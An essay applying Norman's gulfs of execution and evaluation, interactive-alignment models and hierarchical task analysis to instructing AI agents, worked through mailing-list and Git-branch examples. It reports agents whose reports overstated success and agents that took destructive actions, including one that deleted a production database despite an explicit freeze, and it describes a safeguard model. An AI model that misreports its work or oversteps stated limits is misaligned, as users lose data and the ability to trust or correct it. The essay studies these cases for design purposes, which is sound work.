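# The gulfs of execution and evaluation in instructing AI agents

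## The gulfs of execution and evaluation, and what an agent changes

In human-computer interaction, the gulf of execution is the gap between what a user wants and the input that would make the system do it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system has done and what the user can perceive and judge of it. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman and his colleagues Edwin Hutchins and James Hollan developed both ideas in the mid-1980s at the University of California, San Diego, when most people still used computers by typing commands.

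Researchers now apply the gulfs to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, files, websites or accounts on a user's behalf to carry out a task in several steps, such as booking a flight, repairing a program or clearing out a mailbox. Delegation means giving an agent both a task and some discretion over how to do it. When the agent does something the user didn't mean, the instruction may have left out something important, the user may have had no way to see what was going on, or the model might have done the same thing however clear the instruction was. Norman's gulfs deal well with the first two possibilities, but it is much less clear how far they apply to the third.

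### Seven stages and one letter

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) starts from the observation that people's goals, which they hold in their own terms, rarely match the physical quantities that a machine's controls change. In a bath with two taps and two spouts, for example, the bather cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the taps set the flow of hot and the flow of cold. To make the water hotter at the same total flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once, which is a small gulf of execution. Telling whether the two streams together are the right temperature is a small gulf of evaluation. A single-lever tap with one spout narrows both gulfs.

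Norman distinguished seven stages in pursuing a goal and checking whether it has been reached: establishing the goal, forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions, executing it, perceiving the state of the system, interpreting that state, and evaluating it against the goal and the intention. His worked example is writing a letter on a word processor of the time, where the writer put formatting codes into the text and saw the finished layout only on paper.

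The writer's *goal* is to get a message to somebody. A printed draft doesn't look right, so the writer forms an *intention* to improve the letter's appearance. As Norman pointed out, that gives little hint of how to do it. After some thought, the writer narrows the intention to turning the indented paragraphs into block paragraphs, and then to replacing every ".pp" code in the file with ".sp". *Specifying* the actions means working out which editor commands will make that replacement, and *executing* them means typing the commands. All the steps from intention to typing help bridge the gulf of execution.

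To cross the gulf of evaluation, the writer first has to form another intention, to format and print the file, because the screen still shows codes. *Perceiving* is looking at the new page. *Interpreting* is recognising the paragraphs on it as block paragraphs. *Evaluating* is comparing the page with each of the writer's intentions, and the answers may differ. The codes may all have changed and the paragraphs may be in block form, but the letter may still look bad. Norman called this the problem of level, and thought the usual displays did nothing to help with it.

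Norman didn't take the stages too literally. He had counted four in earlier versions, and he expected people to skip some and repeat others. Someone monitoring a running process, for example, starts in the middle, with a reading that has drifted out of range, and only then forms a goal. Delayed feedback makes the process harder. Norman owned a refrigerator with two interacting temperature controls, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle after a change. By then, a user could easily have forgotten what the adjustment was.

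### Semantic distance, articulatory distance and direct manipulation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) treats everything that passes between person and machine as a language, including input through switches and steering wheels. It distinguishes two distances within that language to explain what makes a gulf wide or narrow.

Semantic distance is the gap between what the user wants to say and what the expressions of the language mean. It depends on whether the user can say it at all and whether they can say it concisely. Articulatory distance is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. It is smaller when a user moves a cursor left by pushing a mouse left than by typing a command, because the mouse movement resembles its meaning and the typed command does not.

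Both distances also exist on the output side. Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank, but the only gauge shows the current level. The operator can work out the rate only by watching the gauge over time and subtracting mentally. A display of the rate itself removes that semantic distance. Showing the rate as a moving graphic or as a table of numbers affects the articulatory distance.

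Both distances depend on the user's goal as well as the interface. A piano is more direct than a violin for someone who wants to sound a middle C, since it has a key for exactly that note, but a violin is more direct for someone who wants vibrato. Practice can also make an interface feel direct without reducing the distance, because the user learns to cross it without noticing. Hutchins and colleagues mention an expert user of the text editor vi who only has to think of deleting a word and finds that his fingers have typed "dw".

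The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman used the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces that keep both distances short. The object of interest stays in view, the user acts on it physically or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands, and each operation is quick, small and reversible, with a visible effect. A spreadsheet that updates its totals as the user changes a figure comes close. Hutchins and colleagues contrasted this kind of interface, a model world in which the user acts, with an older kind that works like a conversation. In the older kind, an intermediary stands between the user and a world the user can't see.

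They also saw weaknesses in direct manipulation. Repetitive jobs are better done with a script, and it is hard to point to a whole class of things rather than a single object. Giving up conversation also means giving up descriptions such as "rename every photo from last March", which takes seconds to say but an afternoon to do by hand. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages users to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant, agent or coworker. They wondered which users would come to prefer.

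### Stating the outcome instead of the operations

With agents, users again instruct an intermediary through conversation, but this one is far more capable. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen described the shift early, in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023), when the systems still produced text and pictures. He divided the history of interfaces into three periods. Users of the first computers submitted all their instructions at once, often on punched cards, and collected the results the next morning. From about 1964, they gave one command at a time and could see its effect before choosing the next. With generative AI, they state the result they want and leave the steps to the system, which Nielsen called intent-based outcome specification. His example was a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit, which would once have taken hundreds of commands in an image editor.

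People have long used SQL, the database query language, and HTML, the markup language of web pages, to describe an outcome without listing the operations, as *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out. Researchers had also built systems that inferred a user's intention, but *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) notes that those systems could recognise only a bounded set of intentions, such as the plans in a library. Current systems are much less limited.

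With an agent, the writer in Norman's letter example can hand over the first intention, "Improve the appearance of the letter", word for word. This nearly removes the semantic distance in the gulf of execution, if that distance is measured by whether the language can express what the user means. But the agent now makes the decisions that the writer used to make when turning that intention into formatting codes. It might choose block paragraphs, change the typeface, or cut a sentence so that the text fits on one page. The instruction doesn't specify any of these choices. Such an omission is called underspecification when it determines whether the result is what the user wanted.

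In a later essay, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen writes that a usable intent has at least three parts: the outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a delegation boundary that sets what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" contains only the first. The agent also needs to know the budget, which meetings can't be moved, and whether it may buy tickets or should only prepare options. Articulatory distance can also grow, because some goals, like the shape of an object, are easier to draw than to describe.

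The gulf of execution does not close once the agent starts. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a trial in which people could correct a single step of an agent's work. All found this useful, but five hesitated to use it because they could not predict how one correction would change the later steps. Such difficulties have led researchers to add further gulfs to Norman's two, including the gulf of abstraction in *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026).

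### Many actions, some of them permanent

An agent changes evaluation more than execution. The writer who replaced the codes by hand knew what had happened to the file. Nielsen observes that users lack this knowledge when an agent does the work, so the system has to supply it afterwards.

Agents' reports leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' closing reports with their action logs over 5,115 sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a complete report would be as long as the log and users don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. Still, users have to judge dozens of actions from a handful of sentences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis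 of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer than before. The delay brings back Norman's refrigerator problem, because a user who returns after some hours may no longer remember exactly what they asked for.

Shneiderman's operations were small and reversible, but an agent's can be large or irreversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public repositories, ranging from chatbots whose users took part in every exchange to agents that worked largely alone. The same twelve kinds of failure appeared at both ends of this range, but their form changed with autonomy because the system did more between moments of human involvement. Unlike a wrong answer, which can be corrected or withdrawn, an action may destroy whatever is needed to reverse it. One agent, while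 clearing a single project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

In 60 of the incidents, people could see the problem but had no meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved highly autonomous systems. The counts include only incidents that the press reported and the repositories collected, so they are weak evidence of how often such problems occur in ordinary use. They still show that a better display would sometimes have come too late to help.

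### The agent reports on its own work

In Norman's example, the writer evaluated a printed page. With an agent, the user often first sees a summary written by the agent, which can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified the faulty claims in such reports, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. This percentage does not measure how common faulty claims are. In one case, the task required the same database indexes for newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but under one condition its code stopped before ensuring that the indexes existed.

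*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions from everyday use, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This is a share of episodes, so most sessions may have been fine, but the finding shows that a user cannot assume an agent's report accurately describes its work.

An agent's report can also be true but useless. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles for agents, describes an agent that finishes its task and says "All set", leaving the user unaware that it substituted another form of payment. For a flight booking, *SPEAR* recommends giving the price and arrival time, and adding that the arrival is 30 minutes past the user's deadline. As in the water tank example, the better message puts the result in terms of the user's goal, so the traveller doesn't have to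 work out the difference.

Norman anticipated much of this. In 1986 he warned that intelligent tools could turn the user into a bystander, watching while unexplained operations take place. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed the trouble with automatic equipment on inadequate feedback to the people in charge rather than on automation itself. When software agents became a research topic in the 1990s, Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, wanted users always to be able to trace the actual sequence of acts and undo any that were unwarranted. "We don't yet know how to do this," he wrote. He was also dissatisfied with the existing ways of instructing an agent, a problem that the use of ordinary language has since gone a long way towards solving. Coding agents now leave a trace, a record of their steps, tool calls and messages, but reading it takes some of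 the time that the user delegated the task to save, and it doesn't undo the agent's actions.

### Intent failures

An intent failure occurs when what an agent does or produces differs from what its user meant. These failures have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

An *interface problem* is a failure that goes away, without changing the model, when the user can better express or check their intent. An *alignment problem* is a failure that remains even when the model understands the intent and is able to do the task. A *capability failure* occurs when the agent understands the intent and pursues it but can't carry it out. These are working definitions, which later sections examine alongside alternatives.

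Capability failures can be the easiest to recognise. In some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer from screenshots, the screen changes while the agent is still deciding what to do. The agent then clicks based on an outdated screenshot, and a clearer instruction would not prevent this.

Other cases are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Their account fits both an interface problem, which a confirmation screen or a line in the request about not buying anything would have prevented, and what looks more like an alignment problem, in which the model had enough information to infer that "find" did not mean "buy" but bought the eggs anyway.

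In another of their incidents, the user had been clearer: he had imposed an explicit freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to change nothing. It still deleted his production database. Better wording seems unlikely to prevent that kind of failure. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would have saved it, but wouldn't have fixed whatever led the agent to try.

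## Choosing a model of the interaction to locate a breakdown

To find out why an agent did something its user didn't intend, an analyst first has to locate where the exchange went wrong. Norman's two gulfs locate it only roughly, because they describe the use of a machine that performs the operation it receives, whereas an agent makes many decisions of its own between the request and the result. More recent models divide the exchange more finely, and the choice of model affects what the analyst notices.

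### What to do, how to do it and whether it worked

Terry and colleagues split an exchange into the user's input, the system's work and the output, and set an objective for each. Specification alignment means that the user and the system agree on what the outcome should be. Process alignment means that they agree on how the system will produce it. Evaluation alignment means that the user can verify the output and, in a stronger version, understand it. "Alignment" here means an agreement that the user and the system reach during use, which is narrower than the usual sense in AI safety. The paper deliberately leaves out specification gaming and deceptive AI.

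The running example is the request "Write a TODO app", which doesn't mention a programming language, a platform or any features. A coding assistant could support specification alignment by replying that the app will use JavaScript and HTML and let people add and delete items. It could support process alignment by naming the libraries and coding style it will use. For evaluation alignment, it could run the finished app in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faults do no harm, and add comments to the code.

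The user faces a gulf where the two sides haven't reached one of these agreements. The specification gulf corresponds to Norman's gulf of execution, except that the user now describes an outcome instead of choosing an operation. The validation gulf corresponds to the gulf of evaluation. Norman was concerned with whether users could tell what state the system was in, but users of AI agents also have to judge a product that may be beyond their expertise or too long to read.

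The process gulf spans both of Norman's gulfs, execution and evaluation. A developer who wants to keep a certain library out of the TODO app has a problem of execution. The same developer faces a problem of evaluation when reading the list of libraries to decide whether to trust the app. The process gulf also reflects the difference between how people and models work. An image generator, unlike a painter, starts from random noise. A complete log may therefore fail to close the gulf if the user doesn't understand its terms. One remedy is what Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process, a simpler version of the work that the user can control. In one spreadsheet system, the user edits a plain-language version of the generated code, and the system then writes new code from the edited version.

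Some gulfs in this model of the interaction stem from the AI rather than the interface. For example, Terry and colleagues count early language models' poor instruction-following as a specification gulf, and developers narrowed it largely by training the models differently. An analyst who identifies the gulf knows where the breakdown happened, but not whether to change the interface or the language model.

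### Before the user types anything

Terry and colleagues begin with the user's input, while *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) begins earlier, when the user forms an intention. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that interface research had mostly taken this stage for granted. The designer of a word processor didn't need to ask why somebody clicked "Bold", but an empty prompt box gives users far less guidance about what to want or how to ask for it.

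The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a user's first intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get a generic toast. To get a good one, they have to work out that it is for a retirement party, should last about five minutes, and needs a joke and a mention of golf. Subramonyam and colleagues describe three gaps that can make this difficult.

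The *capability gap* is the user's difficulty in working out how to do the task in a way the model can carry out. Someone who asks a model to cut a two-page text to one page may not have considered which points to keep. Even familiar tasks cause trouble, since it is hard to write out every step of making a sandwich without making one. The name is a little misleading, because the gap lies in the user's planning, not in the agent's capability.

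The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of putting an intention into words that produce the right result. This difficulty is greater when a small change in wording can change the output.

The *intentionality gap* appears when the output arrives. A user who skipped the planning has no standard of their own to judge it by and can't say whether the model could do better. This differs from the gulf of evaluation, which Subramonyam and colleagues attribute to unclear feedback from the system. The user may find the toast for Taylor easy to read and still not know whether it is the right toast, so a clearer display wouldn't help.

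Anyone who uses these labels should define them. *Envisioning*, a one-page abstract by Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), uses "intentionality gap" for not knowing what the task should be and "capability gap" for not knowing what to expect of the output, which nearly reverses the 2024 usage.

The evidence for the model is thin. The 2024 paper draws on cognitive science and earlier studies of prompting, examines three interfaces (ChatGPT, the art tool Spellburst and the code editor Cursor), and looks for design patterns in 12 other systems. It does not test whether prompts with a clearer intention produce more satisfying results, and leaves that to future work. The 2025 abstract says the model is based on protocols of people prompting AI systems, but reports neither the number of participants nor any findings. The gaps are plausible, but neither publication shows how common each one is or whether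 two analysts would code the same case the same way.

### Who needed to tell whom, and when

Both of these models grew out of systems that mostly return text, code or pictures. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on agents. It starts from common ground, a term from the psychology of conversation for the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share. It lists twelve challenges in establishing common ground, sorted by who has to tell whom and when.

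The user has to tell the agent what to achieve, which preferences to respect and what to do differently next time. The agent has to convey what it can do and what it is about to do before it acts, what it is doing as it works, and whether it achieved the goal or caused side effects once it has finished. Four more challenges apply throughout: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to take into account.

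The usefulness of a message depends on its timing. In one of the paper's examples, a user approves an agent's plan for buying business supplies. The plan looks fine, but the agent then finds that the cheapest shop won't ship the item until next month. Only a message during the work would catch this problem.

Another example shows how hard it is to convey what an agent can do. When asked to chart a public dataset, ChatGPT used simulated data. ChatGPT could sometimes browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew only that it could browse would have expected real data.

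Bansal and colleagues drew the list from the literature and their own experience building agents, and they don't claim it is complete. It works better as a checklist than as a theory of why communication fails.

### One failure, coded three ways

Suppose the secretary of a choral society tells an agent, "Tidy up our mailing list and send out the spring newsletter." The agent merges duplicate entries, deletes 63 contacts who haven't opened an email in a year, and sends the newsletter to the rest. It reports that it has cleaned the list and sent the newsletter to 412 members. A week later, a paid-up member complains that she didn't receive it. Her email program blocks the tracking that records when someone opens a message, so she looked inactive. The mailing service can't restore deleted contacts.

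| What happened | Interactive alignment | Gulf of envisioning | Communication challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tidy up" left open who should stay | Specification gulf | Instruction gap if the secretary had a rule in mind; capability gap if she hadn't worked one out | What to achieve; which preferences to respect |
| The agent used opened emails as its test | Process gulf | No code | What the agent is doing |
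| It deleted 63 contacts for good | No separate code | No code | What the agent is about to do; side effects |
| It reported only a total | Validation gulf | Intentionality gap if she had no idea what total to expect | Whether it achieved the goal; level of detail |

The model of Terry and colleagues gives the tidiest account, and it points to features that a designer could add, such as a statement of the removal rule before the agent applies it. But the line between "what" and "how" is hard to hold. For the agent, the test of opened emails was a method. For the secretary, who stayed on the list *was* the outcome. Two analysts could reasonably file the same decision under specification and under process, so they need to agree on a rule before they start. (One possible rule is to count a decision as specification whenever the user would object to a different result.)

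An analyst who codes by the gulf of envisioning has to consider whether the secretary had any rule in mind when she typed the request, a question the other two models leave out. The agent's trace doesn't show this, so somebody has to ask her. However, the model has no category for the deletion, because it covers users judging output in front of them, and the deletion damaged something the secretary wasn't looking at.

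The list of communication challenges covers the deletion and identifies the last moment at which a message would have saved the contacts. It also produces seven codes for one small failure without ranking them. An analyst who counted codes across many failures would therefore give the most weight to the messiest cases.

Suppose instead that the secretary had added, "Don't remove anyone," and the agent had still removed the same 63 people. This may be an alignment problem, but none of the models shows it well. Terry and colleagues separate interpreting a specification correctly from carrying it out well, so the case may fall outside specification alignment. Bansal and colleagues would probably put it under "which preferences should the agent respect?" Their examples there include an agent that exposes sensitive data after its user has explicitly forbidden sharing it. They say that the agent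 "misunderstands or fails to properly recognize" the constraint. A preference that the user never stated and an order that the agent disregarded would therefore get the same code. To tell them apart, an analyst has to record separately what the user said.

### Intentions that form during the work

All this coding assumes that the user had an intention to communicate. Terry and colleagues define specification alignment partly as confirming that the system's interpretation of the outcome matches the user's, so the user must have one. Bansal and colleagues treat the goal as information for the user to pass on. Even Subramonyam and colleagues, who take seriously how users form intentions, mostly want them to do so before writing the prompt.

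The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged this way of thinking in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which opens by contrasting two navigators described by earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an objective and responds to the wind, waves and stars. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman argued that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully people plan it. Plans are a resource that people draw on as they act, but they don't determine what people do. A plan stated in advance has to be vague to leave room for unforeseeable circumstances, and an account of it given afterwards leaves out the improvising.

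Later in *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can omit most of the detail because the traveller will also see the terrain. The comparison describes well what goes wrong with an instruction like "Tidy up our mailing list". If the secretary had done the job herself, she would have come across the name of an elderly alto who never opens emails and known at once to keep her on the list. Instead, she gave the instruction to an agent that could see the list but didn't know the alto, and she never looked through the list herself.

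Suchman's own case study was of a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system took the user's answers to a few questions as a statement of intent, selected a plan and displayed instructions for it. In one session, the users found their copied pages in the wrong order and started again. The machine could detect a closed cover but not the marks on a page, so it could not detect that the first attempt had failed.

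To analyse such sessions, Suchman wrote them out in four columns: the user's actions that the machine couldn't detect, the user's actions that it could, the machine's actions that the user could see, and the design rationale behind those machine actions. Confusion showed up as a mismatch between the columns. The layout suits agents too, because the analyst doesn't need to know in advance what the user intended. But the rationale is harder to fill in for an agent. The copier followed a plan that its designers had written down, whereas the analyst has to get an agent's reasons from its trace or from its own explanations, which may be wrong.

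*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* tested Suchman's view on coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions that had both a stated plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. How far an agent strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to change its code. The further an agent strayed, the more the sequence of steps in its final report resembled the plan rather than the log, much as Suchman would have expected of an account given afterwards.

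This evidence gives an analyst reason not to treat every difference between an agent's plan and its trace as a breakdown. However, it concerns agents' plans, not how users form intentions. It also doesn't settle the old argument over whether plans control action. Suchman's critics replied that they do and that departures are exceptions, and these agents did carry out most of what they had planned.

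Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, makes a different objection in *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), disputing the idea that people can now program simply by saying what they want. Sarkar argues that prompts don't carry intentions transparently and that generative AI also supplies intentions of its own. The main evidence is what Sarkar calls mechanised convergence, the tendency of work produced with generative AI to become more alike. Sarkar concedes that this is an effect across many users, and that any one of them may experience the system as a passive translator. Some of this convergence may also occur because people accept the same default for a detail they don't care about, in which case the AI hasn't displaced an intention.

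Sarkar also argues that intentions are hard to form, and that people often form them by working against resistance. A carpenter decides where to cut after looking at the grain of the wood. In exploratory programming, the programmer starts without a clear goal and writes code to find one. An agent that removes all the resistance may also remove the moments when its user would have made decisions.

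*How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 systems, makes these objections easier to use by separating three reasons a detail may be missing. The intent is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would do, as with the hour the newsletter goes out. It is *underexpressed* if the secretary had a rule for removing people but didn't state it. It is *indeterminate* if she had no rule but would accept some removals and reject others once she saw them.

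Each calls for a different response from the agent. For an underconstrained detail, a sensible default that the user can change is enough. For an underexpressed one, the agent can propose an interpretation and ask the user to confirm it. If the intent is indeterminate, a list of the 63 names would probably help more than a question such as "Which contacts should I remove?", because the secretary doesn't know the answer yet.

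The review also found that almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative wish from a firm decision. Most would treat "We should probably thin out that list" as an order. The review suggests previewing an action when the user's commitment is weak and carrying it out when it is strong. It covers tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and it records what each design assumes about its users, not what the users had in mind. Applying it to an agent that manages a mailing list therefore goes beyond what it studied, but the distinction between tentative and firm seems more important there because discarding a draft is easier than undoing a deletion.

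Defenders of the earlier models can answer much of this. Terry and colleagues allow alignment to happen during the work or after it, and don't require complete agreement before the system acts. They point out that it is often quicker to generate some code and correct it than to specify it fully. Bansal and colleagues describe common ground as something the two sides keep building throughout use and afterwards.

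Subramonyam and colleagues grant that users constantly adapt their intentions, but warn that users who rely on this tend to fixate on the first version they see and make small repairs to it, when they might have wanted something quite different. Their paper cites a study of artists who drew still lifes, in which those who spent time handling and rearranging the objects produced more original work. The study supports thinking before execution, but it also supports Sarkar, because the artists did their thinking while handling the objects.

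These replies work for drafts and for code that a user can revert, but not for the 63 contacts. If the secretary discovers what she wants only when she sees the result, it is too late. This is why Terry and colleagues want users to be able to check the specification first when an action is costly or can't be undone.

Interviewing the secretary after the complaint could mislead the analyst, because she may sincerely say that she had always meant to keep the quiet members even if she hadn't decided that beforehand. Suchman's point about plans told afterwards applies to users as much as to navigators. It is safer to write down what the user wants, and what they haven't decided, before the agent starts, and then to note when each new preference appears. If a preference appears only after the damage, the agent can't have disregarded it, though it could still have asked before deleting any members.

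## Analysing the task before writing the instruction

People writing instructions for an agent list whatever comes to mind, and the decisions that later cause trouble are often ones they didn't think of. Task analysis makes finding those decisions more systematic by breaking a goal into subgoals, operations and the rules that order them. The analyst can then see where the work could go wrong before anyone writes an instruction.

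### Goals, operations, plans and a rule for stopping

Hierarchical task analysis dates from the 1960s, when automation was taking over the physical effort in industrial plants and leaving operators with more mental work. Time-and-motion studies, which list a worker's movements, suited repetitive jobs but missed much of what these operators did. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains that people may reach the same goal in different ways, so a list of actions can mislead anyone who doesn't know their purpose. The method, which Annett helped to invent, therefore starts from goals.

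The analyst describes the goal as a state of affairs, asks what evidence would show that somebody had reached it, and divides it into subgoals. The subgoals shouldn't overlap, and together they should cover the whole goal. In an example that Annett takes from a textbook by Shepherd, running a supermarket checkout divides into setting up the till, dealing with customers' purchases, closing the till, cleaning the conveyor belt and calling the supervisor. Dealing with purchases divides further into pricing the items, taking payment and so on.

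Each part is an operation with a goal, an input that sets it off, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. When the goal is to price a tin of soup, the input is the tin at the front of the belt, the action is scanning it, and the feedback is the price on the display. Annett thinks analysts often neglect feedback, partly because they describe tasks as "do x" when they should write "achieve state x".

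A plan is the rule that sets the order of the operations under a goal. It may be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or a requirement to do two things at once. The cashier cleans the belt only after a spillage, and enters a price differently if the goods are loose, the barcode is missing or the scanner can't read it. Such conditions are easy to leave out, so Annett advises asking what might happen as well as what should happen.

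An analyst could keep dividing operations indefinitely. In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, p × c, is acceptably low. If an operation fails once in a hundred times and each failure costs $5, the product is five cents, and hardly anyone would analyse the operation further. If each failure costs $50,000, the product is $500. Analysts often lack data for both numbers and have to estimate them.

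The method carries over to agents fairly easily. Annett says that an operation may belong to a machine as well as a person, and Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists the allocation of functions among its established uses. For delegation, p can stand for the chance that the agent will decide a point wrongly if the instruction doesn't settle it. The product then ranks the points that the instruction should settle.

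### Why GOMS fits delegation less well

GOMS, another classic form of task analysis, describes what a practised user does. The name stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Card, Moran and Newell introduced it in 1983, and *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques* (John and Kieras, 1994) illustrates it with text editing. Suppose the goal is to delete a phrase. The operators are actions such as moving the mouse, clicking and pressing the delete key. One method is to select the phrase and press delete once, and another is to put the cursor at the end and press delete once per character. A selection rule describes how the user picks between them, for example by using the first method for any phrase longer than eight characters.

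Because each operator has an estimated duration, an analyst can predict how long a task will take before anyone has built the system. John and Kieras estimate that moving a phrase with the cut and paste menus takes 14.38 seconds. Since the aim is to predict time, a GOMS analyst can stop at operators whose duration doesn't depend on the context, whereas an analyst using the p × c rule keeps breaking down an operation as long as it might contain a serious failure.

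John and Kieras give three restrictions on GOMS. It covers only knowledge of how to do something, and only routine skill, which the user has practised until the steps no longer need problem-solving. The analyst also has to supply the list of the user's goals, and GOMS can't correct that list if it's wrong.

All three limits apply to delegation. The agent takes over most of the routine work, and the user must decide what they want, which may differ every time. A GOMS model could predict quite well how long it takes to type "clean up old branches", but the problem with that request is what it leaves out. GOMS would be more useful for routine parts of supervision, such as finding and pressing the button that stops an agent.

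### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers who use the version-control system Git work on changes in parallel copies of a project, called branches, to avoid disturbing the main version. When a change is ready, they merge it into the main branch, and the old branch often remains. A branch may exist on the programmer's computer, on a shared team server, or on both.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic counts this as overeager behaviour, one of four causes of dangerous actions it identifies. Anthropic says its newer safeguard, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would block the command because the request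 was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

The user's goal, expressed as a desired state, might be that the project contains only branches somebody still needs. One way to divide this goal is as follows.

| Subgoal | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Set the limits | 1.1 Choose the user's computer, the server or both; 1.2 Choose whose branches to consider |
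| 2. Find the old branches | 2.1 Decide what "old" means; 2.2 List the branches that fit |
| 3. Check each branch | 3.1 Look for work that isn't in the main branch; 3.2 Find out whether anybody still needs it |
| 4. Remove the branch | 4.1 Choose between deleting and archiving; 4.2 Do it |
| 5. Confirm the result | 5.1 Compare the lists of branches before and after |

The plan is for the agent to do steps 1 and 2 in order, then step 3 for each branch on the list. If a branch passes both checks, the agent does step 4; otherwise, it keeps the branch and mentions it in the report. When the list is finished, it does step 5. In Anthropic's short account, the agent goes from step 2 to step 4 with no mention of checks in between.

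The analyst then marks whether the answer to each decision is *stated* in the request, *discoverable* from the environment (the date of a branch's last change, for instance) or *known only to the user*. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Here p is the chance that an agent given only the original four words would decide wrongly, and c is the number of hours of work people would lose as a result.

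| Decision | Where the answer lies | p (invented) | c in hours (invented) | p × c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 Computer or server? | Known only to the user | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| 3.2 Does anybody still need it? | Discoverable only in part | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |
| 1.2 Whose branches? | Known only to the user | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 3.1 Does it hold unmerged work? | Discoverable | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 2.1 What does "old" mean? | Known only to the user | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
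| 4.1 Delete or archive? | Known only to the user | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Branches, or something else? | Stated | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |

If the user will accept an expected loss of up to one hour on any single decision, the instruction can ignore the last two lines but should address the other five. "Old" is the word the agent is most likely to get wrong, but it ranks only fifth because losing a branch does little harm, whatever its age, if nobody needs it and its work is already in the main version.

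The phrase "only on my computer" settles the first line and nearly settles two others, since it rules out deleting colleagues' branches on the server. It doesn't cover unmerged work, and deleting that work locally may even do more harm, because a branch the user never uploaded could be the only copy. The agent can find unmerged work only if it checks, so the instruction should make the check a condition of deletion. The result might read: "Delete old branches from my computer only. Old means no changes for 90 days. If a branch contains work that isn't in the main branch, keep it and tell me."

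If the user did want the server cleaned, better wording wouldn't be enough. A colleague on leave may be the only person who knows that a branch nobody has touched since the summer still matters, so neither the user nor the agent can settle 3.2. The agent could prepare a list and delete nothing until the colleagues had seen it.

The ranking depends on guesses. If p for the first line were 0.2, its product would drop to 4 and it would come third. It would still be well above the threshold, which matters more than its rank. Anthropic's safeguard uses a stricter standard, under which anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user writing instructions to that standard would also have to specify whether to delete or archive.

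Users may also be wrong about what they know. Annett recalls that even skilled operators weren't clear what cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked some of their sources of information showed that they were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery, not the sight of the product. A programmer who says that "old" means 90 days may also go by something else in practice, such as who created the branch. As with the choral society's contacts, a list of real examples would probably reveal more than a question about the rule.

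Analysing a task takes skill and time. Annett cites a small study in which students with some training analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea, and did it poorly. Only half of the professional analyses in one survey stated a stopping rule. Analysts rarely, if ever, report testing whether their recommendations worked. When a request takes a few seconds to type, a full analysis makes sense mainly if the task will recur or a mistake would be serious.

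### What agents do when the instruction is silent

Experiments on underspecified instructions give some idea of what the real probabilities might be. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the one closest to the branches case. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, they tested five combinations of model and coding agent on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, including deleting stale branches. They wrote each request in 32 versions, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

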